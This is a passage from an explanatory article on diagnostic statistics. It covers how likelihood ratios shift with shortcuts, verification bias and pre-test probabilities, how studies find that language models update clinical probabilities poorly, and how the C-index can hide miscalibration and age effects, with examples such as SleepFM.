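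A model can also fail in a new hospital because it learned a shortcut, a feature that is associated with the disease in the training images but not caused by it. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and the model learns to recognize that machine's images. If 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others have portable X-rays, the feature has a likelihood ratio of 6. In a hospital that uses the same machine for everyone, the ratio is 1. Van Amsterdam gives the similar example of yellow fingers as a predictor of lung cancer. Smoking causes both, so their association can change from one population to another.

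### Missing and mistaken diagnoses

A measured likelihood ratio also depends on which patients receive the reference standard. Doctors are often reluctant to order an invasive procedure such as a biopsy after a negative test, so studies tend to confirm positive results more thoroughly than negative ones. This is called verification bias.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of them have the disease. The test gives 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 90 false positives and 810 true negatives. If researchers check every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, they find 2 of the 20 missed cases. The likelihood ratios they report then depend on how they count the people they didn't check.

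| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | 80% | 90% | 8.0 | 0.22 |
| Leave out the people not checked | 98% | 47% | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| Count the people not checked as healthy | 98% | 90% | 10 | 0.03 |

Both shortcuts make a negative result look far more reassuring than it is.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, calls verification bias the main limitation of the evidence. Only seven of the studies used a cancer registry to check for cancer in women with negative screens. The other six counted only the cancers that screening had found.

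Kelly and colleagues evaluated Google's system in 115,973 women, using two definitions of which cancers to count. When they counted only cancers found at the screening visit, sensitivity was 91.3% and specificity 94.1%, giving an LR+ of 15 and an LR− of 0.09. When they also counted cancers diagnosed during the following 39 months, sensitivity fell to 54.1% and specificity was 94.3%, giving an LR+ of 9.5 and an LR− of 0.49. A negative result therefore lowers the odds of cancer by 91% under the first definition and by 51% under the second.

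The longer follow-up included 2,001 cancers, but 789 of them were found only at the next routine screen, about three years later, and some of those may not have existed at the first mammogram. The lower sensitivity is the right one for a woman asking about the next three years, but if she is asking whether she has cancer today, the true sensitivity probably lies between the two estimates.

Errors in the reference standard can also make the measured ratios depend on prevalence, even when the AI tool works equally well everywhere. Barton and colleagues distinguish a test's real sensitivity, which concerns people who have the disease, from its measured sensitivity, which concerns people who test positive on the reference standard.

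A tool with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a true LR+ of 9 and a true LR− of 0.11. Suppose the reference test misses 10% of sick people and wrongly labels 4% of healthy people as sick, and its mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. In a group where half the people have the disease, researchers would measure an LR+ of 4.9 and an LR− of 0.16. In a group where 5% have it, they would measure an LR+ of 5.1 and an LR− of 0.52.

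The LR− is so much worse in the second group because healthy people greatly outnumber sick ones. Out of 10,000 people, the reference test correctly labels 450 as sick and wrongly labels another 380 healthy people as sick. The AI tool correctly gives most of those 380 a negative result, but the study counts each of these results as a missed case.

If the tool and the reference standard share mistakes, the bias can instead make the tool look better than it is. For example, a model trained on one pathologist's labels may copy that pathologist's errors, which will inflate its measured accuracy if the same pathologist labels the test slides.

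### Comparison with predictive values

Despite these problems, likelihood ratios usually vary less than predictive values from one group of patients to another when the disease causes the findings, because a difference in prevalence alone doesn't change likelihood ratios.

When the mix of patients also differs, neither the probability of disease nor the likelihood ratio transfers exactly. Elie and Coste's smear data can be used to compare the errors. Suppose a doctor at the referral clinic has only the results from routine screening, or the reverse. The doctor can either use the other setting's probability directly or combine its likelihood ratio with the local prevalence.

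| Patient | Actual probability of disease | Borrowed probability | Using a borrowed likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral clinic, positive smear | 79% | 41% | 95% |
| Referral clinic, negative smear | 16% | 2% | 34% |
| Screening, positive smear | 41% | 79% | 12% |
| Screening, negative smear | 1.8% | 16% | 0.7% |

The likelihood ratio gives a closer estimate than the borrowed probability in three of the four cases, but two of those three estimates are still badly wrong. The borrowed probability is slightly closer for a negative smear at the referral clinic. A ratio measured in the right setting would have avoided all four errors, which is why Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend evaluating a test in the population that will use it.

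Predictive values can carry over from one group of patients to another better than likelihood ratios do when the predictors cause the disease, as they often do in prognosis. Suppose 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers develop a disease within ten years, wherever they live. In a town where half the people smoke, smoking has a likelihood ratio of 1.75 for the disease. In a town where 10% smoke, the ratio is 3.6. The predictive value of smoking is 20% in both towns.

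Van Amsterdam looked for this pattern in published heart disease models and found that AUROCs varied more on external validation for prognostic models than for diagnostic models. But only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak evidence that diagnostic accuracy is stable. Van Amsterdam also points out that similar results at two hospitals are weak evidence of stability if the hospitals treat similar patients. We have better evidence that a likelihood ratio will hold at the next hospital if it has stayed the same as prevalence changed.

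## Combining an AI result with what the clinician already knows

A likelihood ratio from the right setting still gives a wrong answer if the doctor applies it to the wrong odds. This can happen when the pre-test probability is unrelated to the patient, when the AI's output already includes the prevalence of the disease, or when the output reflects evidence the doctor has already counted.

### Choosing the pre-test probability

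Researchers who pool studies of AI tools sometimes finish with a Fagan nomogram, which requires them to choose a pre-test probability. In *Assessment of the Diagnostic Performance and Clinical Impact of AI*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose 50% for AI that detects fatty liver. A positive result then raises the probability of fatty liver to 93%, and a negative result lowers it to 4%.

At a pre-test probability of 50%, the pre-test odds are 1, so the post-test odds equal the likelihood ratio. The 93% is the pooled LR+ of about 14 written as a probability, and it doesn't describe any particular group of patients. Song and colleagues cite a worldwide fatty liver prevalence of about 38%, with estimates from 5% to 46% in individual studies. The same positive result would mean an 89% chance of fatty liver at a prevalence of 38%, but a 42% chance at a prevalence of 5%.

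*Application of artificial intelligence in non-invasive cardiovascular imaging for coronary artery disease* (Liu, Reis and colleagues, 2025) also assumed a pre-test probability of 50%. It pooled nine studies of AI used to detect coronary arteries narrowed by at least half. For a whole patient, the LR+ was 2.98 and the post-test probability was 75%. For a single vessel, they were 6.74 and 87%, so a positive result looks more certain for a vessel than for a patient.

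But a patient with one narrowed vessel usually has healthy ones too, so the two pre-test probabilities can't both be 50%. In one of the nine studies, with 165 patients and 680 vessels, the published accuracy figures imply that about 90% of the patients and 36% of the vessels had such a narrowing. With the pooled ratios, a positive result raises these probabilities to 96% for a patient and 79% for a vessel, which reverses the order. A pre-test probability of 90% would be far too high for most people with chest pain, because all nine studies used invasive angiography as the reference standard, and doctors seldom order it without good reason. For someone with a pre-test probability of 10%, a positive result means only a 25% chance of such a narrowing.

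*Artificial intelligence for pathologic myopia classification based on the META-PM system* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did better by using three prevalences as pre-test probabilities. It pooled ten studies of AI that detects pathologic myopia (severe short-sightedness with damage to the back of the eye) and obtained an LR+ of 44.66 and an LR− of 0.05. The table applies these ratios to each pre-test probability.

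| Group | Pre-test probability | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 2% | 48% | 0.1% |
| Patients in the pooled studies | 25.3% | 94% | 1.7% |
| People with high myopia | 47.4% | 98% | 4.3% |

(For primary care, the review prints 53.6% after a positive result, which would require an LR+ of about 57.)

An LR+ of 44.66 is very strong evidence by any rule of thumb, yet about half of positive results in primary care would be wrong. Among 10,000 people, 200 would have the disease. The AI would flag about 192 of them, along with about 210 of the 9,800 people without the disease. Even this estimate assumes that the ratio holds in primary care, where patients may have milder disease than those in the eye hospitals that supplied many of the images.

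A sensible pre-test probability is the share of people tested at the doctor's own clinic who have the disease, adjusted for what the doctor knows about the patient. If the doctor can only narrow this to between 5% and 15%, it is better to calculate with both ends than to pick a single convenient number. With an LR+ of 5, a positive result would raise the probability to between 21% and 47%.

### When the AI's output already includes prevalence

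Some AI tools give a probability instead of a positive or negative result. That probability is already a post-test probability, because the model learned from its training data both how common the disease was and which findings go with it.

Suppose a model was trained on patients at one hospital, 10% of whom had the disease, and it gives a new patient there a 30% probability of having it. If the doctor knows nothing else about the patient, the probability of disease is 30%. A doctor who treats the output as new evidence and multiplies the pre-test odds of 0.11 by the output odds of 0.43 gets a probability of 4.5%, which is too low because it counts the rarity of the disease twice.

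In a clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease, 30% is too high. To correct it, the doctor can recover the likelihood ratio from the output. For a calibrated model,

output odds = training odds × LR

and therefore

LR = output odds / training odds

The output odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429, and the training odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Dividing the output odds by the training odds gives a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Multiplying the clinic's odds of 0.0204 by 3.9 gives odds of 0.079, or a probability of about 7%.

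The doctor needs to know the prevalence in the training data, which may be artificial. If the developers had used equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the training odds would be 1 and the likelihood ratio 0.43. The same output of 30% would then be evidence against the disease, and the patient's probability in the clinic would be 0.9%. If the developers later recalibrated the model on another group, the prevalence in that group is the one to use.

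The formula also fails if the model isn't calibrated. Suppose only 20% of the hospital patients to whom it assigns a 30% probability have the disease. The likelihood ratio is then 2.25, and the probability in the clinic is 4.4%. A score that only looks like a probability, such as the 0-to-100 mammography score that Blum and colleagues studied, can't go into the formula. Like any likelihood ratio, the result may not hold for a different mix of patients.

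The recovered ratio reflects all the model's inputs. If those included age and sex, the doctor should start from the prevalence in the whole clinic. Starting from an estimate for a 75-year-old man would count his age and sex twice.

An image model can use facts about the patient and the patient's care even if nobody enters them. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that did this. A doctor who has already raised the probability of a fracture because of those facts would count them again when the model flags the X-ray.

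### Two tools and one X-ray

A hospital runs two AI tools on the same chest X-ray, each with an LR+ of 5, and both results are positive. If the pre-test probability is 10%, multiplying the odds by 5 twice gives a post-test probability of 74%. But if the second tool always gives the same answer as the first, it adds no information, and the post-test probability is 36%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct if the two results are conditionally independent. This means that among people with the disease, one tool's result says nothing about the other's, and that the same is true among people without it:

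P(both positive | disease) = P(first positive | disease) × P(second positive | disease)

P(both positive | no disease) = P(first positive | no disease) × P(second positive | no disease)

The condition applies separately among sick people and among healthy people. In a mixed group, two useful tools will tend to agree simply because both respond to the disease.

Two tools that analyse the same image are unlikely to meet this condition. Both may flag an old scar that looks like a tumour, and both may miss a tumour hidden behind the heart. The table shows three possibilities for two tools, each with a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%.

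| Second tool | Both positive, with the disease | Both positive, without the disease | Combined LR | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated errors | 25% | 1% | 25 | 74% |
| Shares many errors with the first | 45% | 6% | 7.5 | 45% |
| Always agrees with the first | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |

In the middle row, the first tool contributes its usual ratio of 5. Among the people it flagged, the second tool flags 90% of the sick and 60% of the healthy, so it contributes a ratio of only 1.5. Researchers can't calculate this 1.5 from the two tools' separate accuracy figures. They have to run both tools on the same patients and calculate a likelihood ratio for each combination of results.

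The same problem arises with one tool and one doctor. If the doctor has already raised their estimate of the probability of cancer because of a shadow on the X-ray, an AI tool that flags the same shadow adds less evidence than its published likelihood ratio suggests.

A program that multiplies the evidence from each clue without checking for overlap can be far too confident. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a program that answers exam questions by counting how often each diagnosis appears near each clue in a large collection of text. It treats the clues as independent once the diagnosis is known. In one question, the program's five clues included "difficulty climbing stairs", "muscle weakness" and "diminished motor strength", which are largely three descriptions of the same problem.

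On 719 questions with five possible answers, the program chose the right diagnosis 47% of the time, about as often as the language model OLMo 7B (44%). But when its score for the chosen answer was above 0.99, it was right only 59% of the time. Overlapping clues probably explain part of this overconfidence, and crude word counts may explain some of the rest. A program can therefore choose the most likely diagnosis fairly often while giving it a badly wrong probability, so exam results are weak evidence that a model updates probabilities correctly. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a marking scheme for language models' answers, includes checks that a model accounts for how common each disease is and doesn't count related findings twice.

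### The information mismatch

*The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (Weisenthal and Chowdhry, 2025) describes an error in the standard way of combining a risk score with a test. For example, a patient has a swollen calf, and the doctor suspects a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. The doctor calculates the Wells score, which turns facts such as swelling and a history of cancer into a pre-test probability. After an ultrasound scan, the doctor looks up the scan's sensitivity and specificity and calculates a post-test probability.

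The pre-test probability describes patients with this patient's swelling and history, but the sensitivity and specificity describe an average over everyone in the published studies. With x for the facts in the Wells score, the correct calculation for a positive scan is

post-test odds = [P(clot | x) / P(no clot | x)] × [P(positive | clot, x) / P(positive | no clot, x)]

The usual calculation leaves x out of the second bracket. This makes no difference if x and the scan result are conditionally independent, but Weisenthal and Chowdhry think they rarely are. A larger clot tends to cause more swelling, which raises the Wells score, and is also easier to see on the scan. (They state the condition as independence between the test and the patient's characteristics. Their equations need independence only among people with a clot and among people without one.)

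Weisenthal and Chowdhry don't estimate the size of the error, but invented figures can show how it works. Suppose the scan finds 95% of clots in very swollen legs and 75% of clots in other legs, with a specificity of 95% in both. If three quarters of clots are in very swollen legs, a study of all patients will report a sensitivity of 90% and an LR− of 0.105.

| Patient | Pre-test probability | After a negative scan, published LR− | After a negative scan, correct LR− |
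|---|---|---|---|
| Very swollen leg | 50% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Other leg | 10% | 1.2% | 2.8% |

The published ratio understates how much a negative scan lowers the first patient's risk and overstates it for the second. The second error is more worrying, because the doctor may send home a patient whose risk is more than twice the calculated figure. For a positive scan, the error would be small in this example, because the correct LR+ is 19 for a very swollen leg and 15 for other legs, and the published value is 18.

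One remedy is to report sensitivity and specificity separately for patients with different characteristics, as Moons, van Es and colleagues did for men and women taking the exercise test. Another is to skip the likelihood ratio and fit a model that predicts the post-test probability directly from the Wells score's items and the scan result, accounting for the overlap between them. Weisenthal and Chowdhry acknowledge that this would require a great many new studies and easy access to various risk calculators. An AI model that takes both the image and the patient's history works the same way, provided that its developers check its calibration and the doctor doesn't count the history again.

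### Whether language models update correctly

Doctors often make mistakes with these calculations, so a language model might do them instead. Recent models can handle the arithmetic when somebody supplies the numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented proteins and experiments whose results had known probabilities, so each problem had a known correct answer. Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule. Reasoning models gave exact answers to problems that a formula can solve, and came close on harder ones when they could also run code. Diagnosis with known test accuracies requires the same kind of calculation, although the task in the paper wasn't medical.

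*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results from seven open models in the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models watched a series of coin flips and predicted the next one. Small models changed their predictions too little, and larger ones often moved theirs too far towards 0 or 1. In a medical task, models tended to push moderately urgent cases towards the extremes. The study read each model's probabilities directly from its next-word predictions for the possible answers, so the model could not work through the problem first. This and the models' age probably explain much of the difference from the reasoning models.

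Diagnosis is harder when the model has to supply the probabilities itself. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 five cases that 553 clinicians had answered in an earlier survey, and ran each case 100 times. One case stated all the numbers needed to calculate the probability after a positive result, which was 2%. GPT-4's median answer was also 2%, and the clinicians' median was 95%.

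Rodman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test in five cases. In the case of possible cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), its median estimate was 3% before the test and 69% after a positive result, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 72. The reference ranges were 1% to 4% before the test and 2% to 11% after a positive result, which imply a ratio of 2 or 3. The clinicians' median estimate after a positive result was equally wrong, at 70%. Across the five cases, GPT-4 made smaller errors than the clinicians after negative results, but its record after positive results was mixed. The study was run in October 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

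A language model's estimates may also reflect how often diseases appear in text rather than in clinics. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* has the subtitle "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". *MoBayes* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 alone with a system in which a language model handles the conversation and a separate program applies Bayes' rule. Across 49 diseases, GPT-5.4 did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones, while the combined system did about equally well on both. The paper attributes the gap partly to the fact that more medical text covers common diseases.

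Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence shouldn't change the answer, because multiplication doesn't depend on order. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), shuffling the evidence changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final diagnostic outcomes, depending on the model. Some of these changes occurred because models could submit a diagnosis before seeing all the evidence. But for most models, the final diagnoses still differed in 6% to 21% of cases where the model had received the same evidence in two different orders and gave similar probabilities at that point.

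*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models released in 2025, GPT-5 Thinking, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout, on four diagnostic tasks. One test checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of a group of patients exercise, and a model puts the risk of diabetes at 10% for those who do and 20% for those who don't, it should give the average, 15%, for a patient whose exercise habits it doesn't know. The AI models' estimates were usually much further from such averages than a simple statistical model's were.

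Yamin and colleagues also asked the models for a probability and a diagnosis in separate conversations. The diagnosis contained information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability lacked. Adding the diagnosis to the probability reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama-4 Scout, but only 5% for GPT-5 Thinking at its high reasoning setting. A doctor who sees only the stated probability therefore misses some of the information available from the model, though not much with the stronger model.

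A model can count evidence twice when its input includes its own earlier estimate. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. A model estimated the risk of ventilation within the next day at up to four times in the first 24 hours, either from current data alone or from current data and its previous estimate. For Qwen3-8B, the main model, including the previous estimate increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%. The average error rose in all eight open models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. The data at each step already summarized the preceding 24 hours, so the previous estimate added little new information.

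Zeng and Zhang then kept the current data fixed and changed the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%. Qwen3-8B's new estimate rose by 26 points on average. If the earlier estimate had been a true pre-test probability and the current data fresh evidence, the change would have multiplied the new odds by 81 under Bayes' rule. If the current data already contained everything behind the earlier estimate, the new estimate shouldn't have moved. Telling the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date reduced its influence slightly but made the predictions less accurate.

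These models performed the task poorly even without an earlier estimate. Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than chance, so the results may not apply to a model that predicts well. No published study seems to have tested whether the leading models of late 2026 revise diagnostic probabilities correctly.

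## What a high concordance index can hide

A likelihood ratio usually misleads when a doctor applies it to the wrong patients or the wrong odds, but even a correct C-index can mislead about the patients in the study, because it doesn't show whether the predicted risks are accurate or whether the model adds any information beyond the patients' ages.

### Wrong risks in the right order

Halving every predicted risk leaves the C-index unchanged, because the order of the risks stays the same. Suppose three patients have true five-year risks of a heart attack of 40%, 20% and 10%, and a clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. If a model predicts half of each true risk, the clinic treats only the first patient, although the second patient's true risk is also above 15%.

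| Patient | Accurate model | Treated | Model with halved risks | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Yes | 20% | Yes |
| B | 20% | Yes | 10% | No |
| C | 10% | No | 5% | No |

The two models have the same C-index, but patient B, whose true risk is 20%, goes untreated under the model with halved risks. Squaring every risk wouldn't change the index either.

A proper scoring rule does detect the halving, because its expected value is best when a model predicts the true probabilities. The Brier score, a common example, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For patient A, the expected score with the accurate prediction is 0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24, and with the halved prediction it is 0.28. Averaged over the three patients, the expected score is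 0.163 for the accurate model and 0.181 for the model with halved predictions.

### Risk by a fixed date

A model can even get a higher C-index by putting patients in the wrong order. In *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019) considered models that predict the risk of an event by a fixed date, such as death within five years. They set a minimal requirement that a measure of such models should never give a prediction a better score than the true risk would get. The C-index fails this requirement because it compares predictions with the order of event times, while a five-year risk concerns only whether the event happens within five years.

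Two patients with the same disease can have survival curves that cross. One has a dangerous operation, with a 40% chance of dying in the first year and no further risk until after year five. The other takes a drug that works for four years and then fails, with a 50% chance of dying during the fifth year. The surgical patient's curve drops to 0.6 and stays there, while the drug patient's stays at 1 and then falls to 0.5, which gives the drug patient the higher five-year risk.

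In 100 pairs of such patients, the surgical patient dies first in 40. The drug patient dies first in 30, which is half of the 60 pairs in which the surgical patient survives. In the remaining 30, both are alive at five years, so those pairs aren't comparable. A model with the correct five-year risks is therefore concordant in 30 of the 70 comparable pairs (43%), while a model that wrongly gives the surgical patient the higher risk is concordant in 40 (57%).

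For the AUROC at five years, the usable pairs are the 20 in which only the surgical patient dies and the 30 in which only the drug patient dies. The correct model is right in 30 of these 50 pairs, or 60%.

Blanche and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, in which a marker affected when people had the event but not their chance of having it by the chosen date. Everyone had the same true risk, so the C-index of the true risk was 50%. A Cox model based on the marker had a C-index of 61.9%. The true risk and the model both had an AUROC of 50% for that date, so the model was no better than chance at predicting who would have the event by then.

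This can't happen if the order of the patients' hazards never changes. A hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among people who haven't yet had it. The Cox model in its usual form assumes a constant order, but the effect of a treatment or a marker often fades over a long follow-up. Statistical tests may miss this, so researchers can't be sure that the order stays constant in their data.

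The AUROC and the C-index can also disagree on real data. Blanche and colleagues examined blood clotting time as a predictor of death or transplant in the liver disease data that Henderson and colleagues also used. For eight-year outcomes, the AUROC was close to chance (0.5), while the C-index was better than chance at every horizon from two to ten years.

Blanche and colleagues recommend the AUROC for the date in question but accept that the C-index may still be useful for predicting the order of events. The AUROC meets their requirement, but halving every predicted risk changes neither it nor the C-index, so researchers still have to check calibration. Changing to another form of concordance may not help either. In *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk*, Gandy and Matcham (2022) found that several versions proposed for risks that change over time don't always give the true model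 the highest score.

### Easy pairs

The C-index also depends on which patients are in the study. Suppose a study follows 1,000 people aged 40 and 1,000 aged 75 for ten years. In that time, 20 of the younger group and 300 of the older group die, with the deaths spread over the ten years in the same way. A model that uses only age gives everyone in a group the same risk.

| Comparable pairs | Number | Counted as concordant |
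|---|---|---|
| One person from each group | 314,000 | 297,000 |
| Two people from the same group | 274,640 | 137,320 (half, because their risks are tied) |

The model's C-index is 434,320/588,640, or 0.74. In a clinic where everyone is 75, the same model would score 0.5. A doctor there already knows the patients' ages and wants to know which 75-year-olds are in danger.

White and Rapsomaniki (2015), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, measured this effect in 349,137 people from 82 studies of heart disease and stroke. They used one Cox model for all the studies, based on age, smoking, blood pressure and two cholesterol measurements. The C-index tended to be substantially higher in studies with a wider spread of ages.

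They then calculated an age-adjusted index, which estimates how well the model orders people of the same age, by removing the part of each person's score that age could predict. The index fell in 77 of the 82 studies, by as much as 0.21. It rose slightly in four small studies and didn't change in one whose participants were all the same age. The adjusted index was not associated with the spread of ages. White and Rapsomaniki recommend this kind of adjustment, at least for age, sex and study centre, whenever researchers compare studies with different mixes of people. Their preferred method relies on the Cox model being correct, so the size of the fall in any one study is approximate.

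An unadjusted C-index is valid, since older people are at higher risk. But a model with a C-index of 0.80 in the general population isn't necessarily better than one with 0.70 in people aged 60 to 65.

### Hard pairs

Pairs of patients with similar risks lower the C-index and can keep it below 0.7 even for a useful model, as Hartman and colleagues argued in the 2023 paper that Statistics Views summarized. Reviewers for medical journals often require a high C-index, so such a model may not be published.

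Hartman and Richards (2026), in *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models*, express the argument mathematically. For each pair, there is some chance that the patient with the higher score has the event first, and this chance depends on how far apart the two scores are. The C-index is the average of these chances over all pairs. If a Cox model is exactly right, the chance is

P(higher-risk patient has the event first) = h / (1 + h)

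where h is the higher patient's hazard divided by the lower patient's. The chance is 52% when h is 1.1, 67% when h is 2, and 83% when h is 5. No model can do better than this, because the rest is luck.

Suppose one patient in ten has five times the hazard of the others, and a model identifies all of these high-risk patients correctly. If researchers follow everyone until the event, 82% of the pairs contain two patients with the same risk and count as half correct. The model ranks the other 18% correctly five times in six. The C-index is therefore 0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.83, or 0.56. If follow-up were so short that few people had the event, it would be about 0.63. A hospital could use this model to decide who needs closer monitoring, even though a journal that required a C-index of 0.7 would reject it.

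In *Concordance probability as a meaningful contrast across disparate survival times*, Devlin and Heller (2021) proposed considering only pairs of patients whose survival times differ by at least a chosen amount. Hartman and Richards object that a doctor sees two patients' scores, not their future survival times, and that the method needs a model with accurate survival probabilities. They prefer to estimate a curve showing how the chance of ordering two patients correctly rises with the difference in their scores. In their simulations, adding a useful predictor changed this curve much more than it changed the C-index. The curve still wouldn't reveal that a model had halved everyone's predicted hazard, because the ratio between any two patients' predicted hazards would be unchanged.

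The average over pairs can also hide a serious mistake about one patient. For example, 100 patients who all die at different times form 4,950 pairs. A model that orders them perfectly, except that it gives the first to die the lowest risk, gets 99 pairs wrong and has a C-index of 0.98. A model that swaps each patient with a neighbour, so that all 100 are one place out, gets only 50 pairs wrong and has a C-index of 0.99. Longato, Vettoretti and Di Camillo (2020), in *A practical perspective on the concordance index for the evaluation and selection*, warn that this indirect relationship between wrong pairs and wrongly predicted patients can lead researchers to choose the worse model.

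### SleepFM

The effect of age is especially relevant to SleepFM, an AI model that predicts future illness from one night in a sleep laboratory. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues trained it on more than 585,000 hours of recordings of brain activity, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing from about 65,000 people (*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, 2026). They evaluated it on 1,041 conditions in 5,019 patients from Stanford's sleep clinic who were not in the training data. The C-index was at least 0.75 for 130 conditions. It was 0.84 for death, 0.85 for dementia and 0.80 for heart failure.

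The Stanford recordings came from people aged 1 to 100, so many pairs were easy to rank. It takes hardly any skill to predict that an 80-year-old will develop dementia before a child does. The disease model received each patient's age and sex directly, but leaving them out wouldn't have solved the problem, because age can be estimated from the recordings. When Thapa and colleagues had SleepFM do this, its estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the patients' real ages and an average error of 7.3 years. Sex makes some pairs easy too. The six-year AUROC for prostate cancer was 0.90, but women can't get prostate cancer and boys almost never do.

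Thapa and colleagues compared SleepFM with a model that used only age, sex, body mass index and race or ethnicity. The table shows the average six-year AUROC in six of their 14 disease categories.

| Category | Demographics only | SleepFM, recordings only | SleepFM with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers and other tumours | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Musculoskeletal | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Circulatory | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
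| Mental disorders | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Blood disorders | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

When given age and sex as well as the recordings, SleepFM did better than the demographic model in all 14 categories, by 0.03 to 0.10. With the recordings alone, it matched the demographic model on tumours and beat it in the other 13 categories. For death, the C-index was 0.84 for SleepFM and 0.79 for the demographic model. Four facts on an admission form therefore gave most of SleepFM's advantage over chance in predicting death, but the recordings added something.

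How much they added is less certain, because the demographic model seems to have used age poorly. Its C-index for developmental delays was only 0.58, compared with 0.80 for SleepFM. Doctors diagnose these conditions mainly in children, so a good model given only age should have scored much higher than 0.58 in a group aged 1 to 100. Part of SleepFM's gain may come from making better use of age.

SleepFM also did well in a group without children. Thapa and colleagues adapted it using 3,291 participants from a separate study of adults aged 40 and over, then tested it on another 2,000. The C-index was 0.81 for stroke, 0.83 for heart failure and 0.86 for death from cardiovascular disease. An age-adjusted index would better measure what a night's recording adds when the doctor already knows the patient's age. For disease prediction, Thapa and colleagues report the C-index and the AUROC, neither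 of which measures calibration.

### An audit of three published models

Lillelund and colleagues used simulated data to support their case against relying on the C-index. Da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, looked for similar problems in published models from outside medicine. They rebuilt models that predict hard-drive failure, default on loans between individuals, and when users will leave question-and-answer websites. The original papers reported no measure of calibration. Da Silva and Alvares set out five hypotheses in July 2026, before running the tests.

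| Hypothesis | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The C-index and the Brier score rank models differently | All three sets | Not supported |
| A model with a C-index of at least 0.90 is poorly calibrated | Hard drives | Supported |
| Treating early repayment as censoring distorts the estimated default rate | Loans | Supported, narrowly |
| Removing a single measurement lowers the C-index by at least 0.03 | Hard drives | Not supported |
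| Prediction error grows at later dates | Websites | Supported |

They tested the hypothesis about calibration with D-calibration, which assesses whole predicted survival curves. For each drive that fails, the researcher finds the height of its predicted curve at the moment of failure. If the curve had fallen to 0.62 by then, the drive goes into the band from 0.6 to 0.7. If the curves are accurate, each of the ten bands should receive about a tenth of the drives. If the model underestimates risk, too many drives fail while their curves are still high and land in the top bands. A drive that is still working when observation ends is split among the bands it could still fall into. A chi-squared test then checks whether the bands are more uneven than chance would explain.

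The hard-drive model had a C-index of 0.96 but failed the test (p = 2.6 × 10⁻¹³⁶). The p-value depends on the sample size, almost 18,000 drives, as well as the size of the error. The model predicted that 3.1% of drives would fail within a year and 12.4% within three years; the actual figures were 4.3% and 14.6%. An error of one or two percentage points is modest, though it could matter to a company deciding how many spare drives to buy. Da Silva and Alvares checked calibration on the same drives they had used to fit the model, so the error on new drives could be larger. The test also assumes that censoring is unrelated to the risk of failure.

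The other two supported hypotheses are weaker evidence against the C-index. The loan hypothesis concerns a method of estimating default rates, not the models' predictions. The estimate was 22.2% when early repayment was treated as censoring and 20.0% with a method that accounts for early repayment. The difference of 2.2 points is barely more than the required two. The hypothesis also required a large enough difference in three of five credit grades, but the data had seven grades. Three of them met the requirement, which satisfies the literal rule but is a smaller proportion than three of five.

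On the websites, the model's Brier score rose from 0.163 for predictions at one year to 0.194 at three years. The score of a Kaplan–Meier curve, which gives every user the same prediction, also rose, from 0.189 to 0.226. Predictions at three years were harder for both, and the model still scored better.

Of the two loan models, the one with the higher C-index (0.656 against 0.650) had the worse time-averaged Brier score (0.547 against 0.481). With only two models to rank, the test couldn't distinguish this reversal from chance, so its failure to find different rankings isn't strong evidence that the two measures agree.

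The hypothesis about single measurements also failed, but the hard-drive model depended heavily on age. Removing three related measures of age and use together lowered its C-index from 0.96 to 0.87. Removing them one at a time had little effect, because the others carried much of the same information. The original study had used only healthy drives more than seven years old, but da Silva and Alvares included healthy drives of all ages in an earlier attempt. The C-index in that attempt was 0.98, and removing the number of hours a drive had been running lowered it by 0.28. The model had mostly learned that older drives fail more often. A medical model can similarly score well by learning that older people become ill or die more often.

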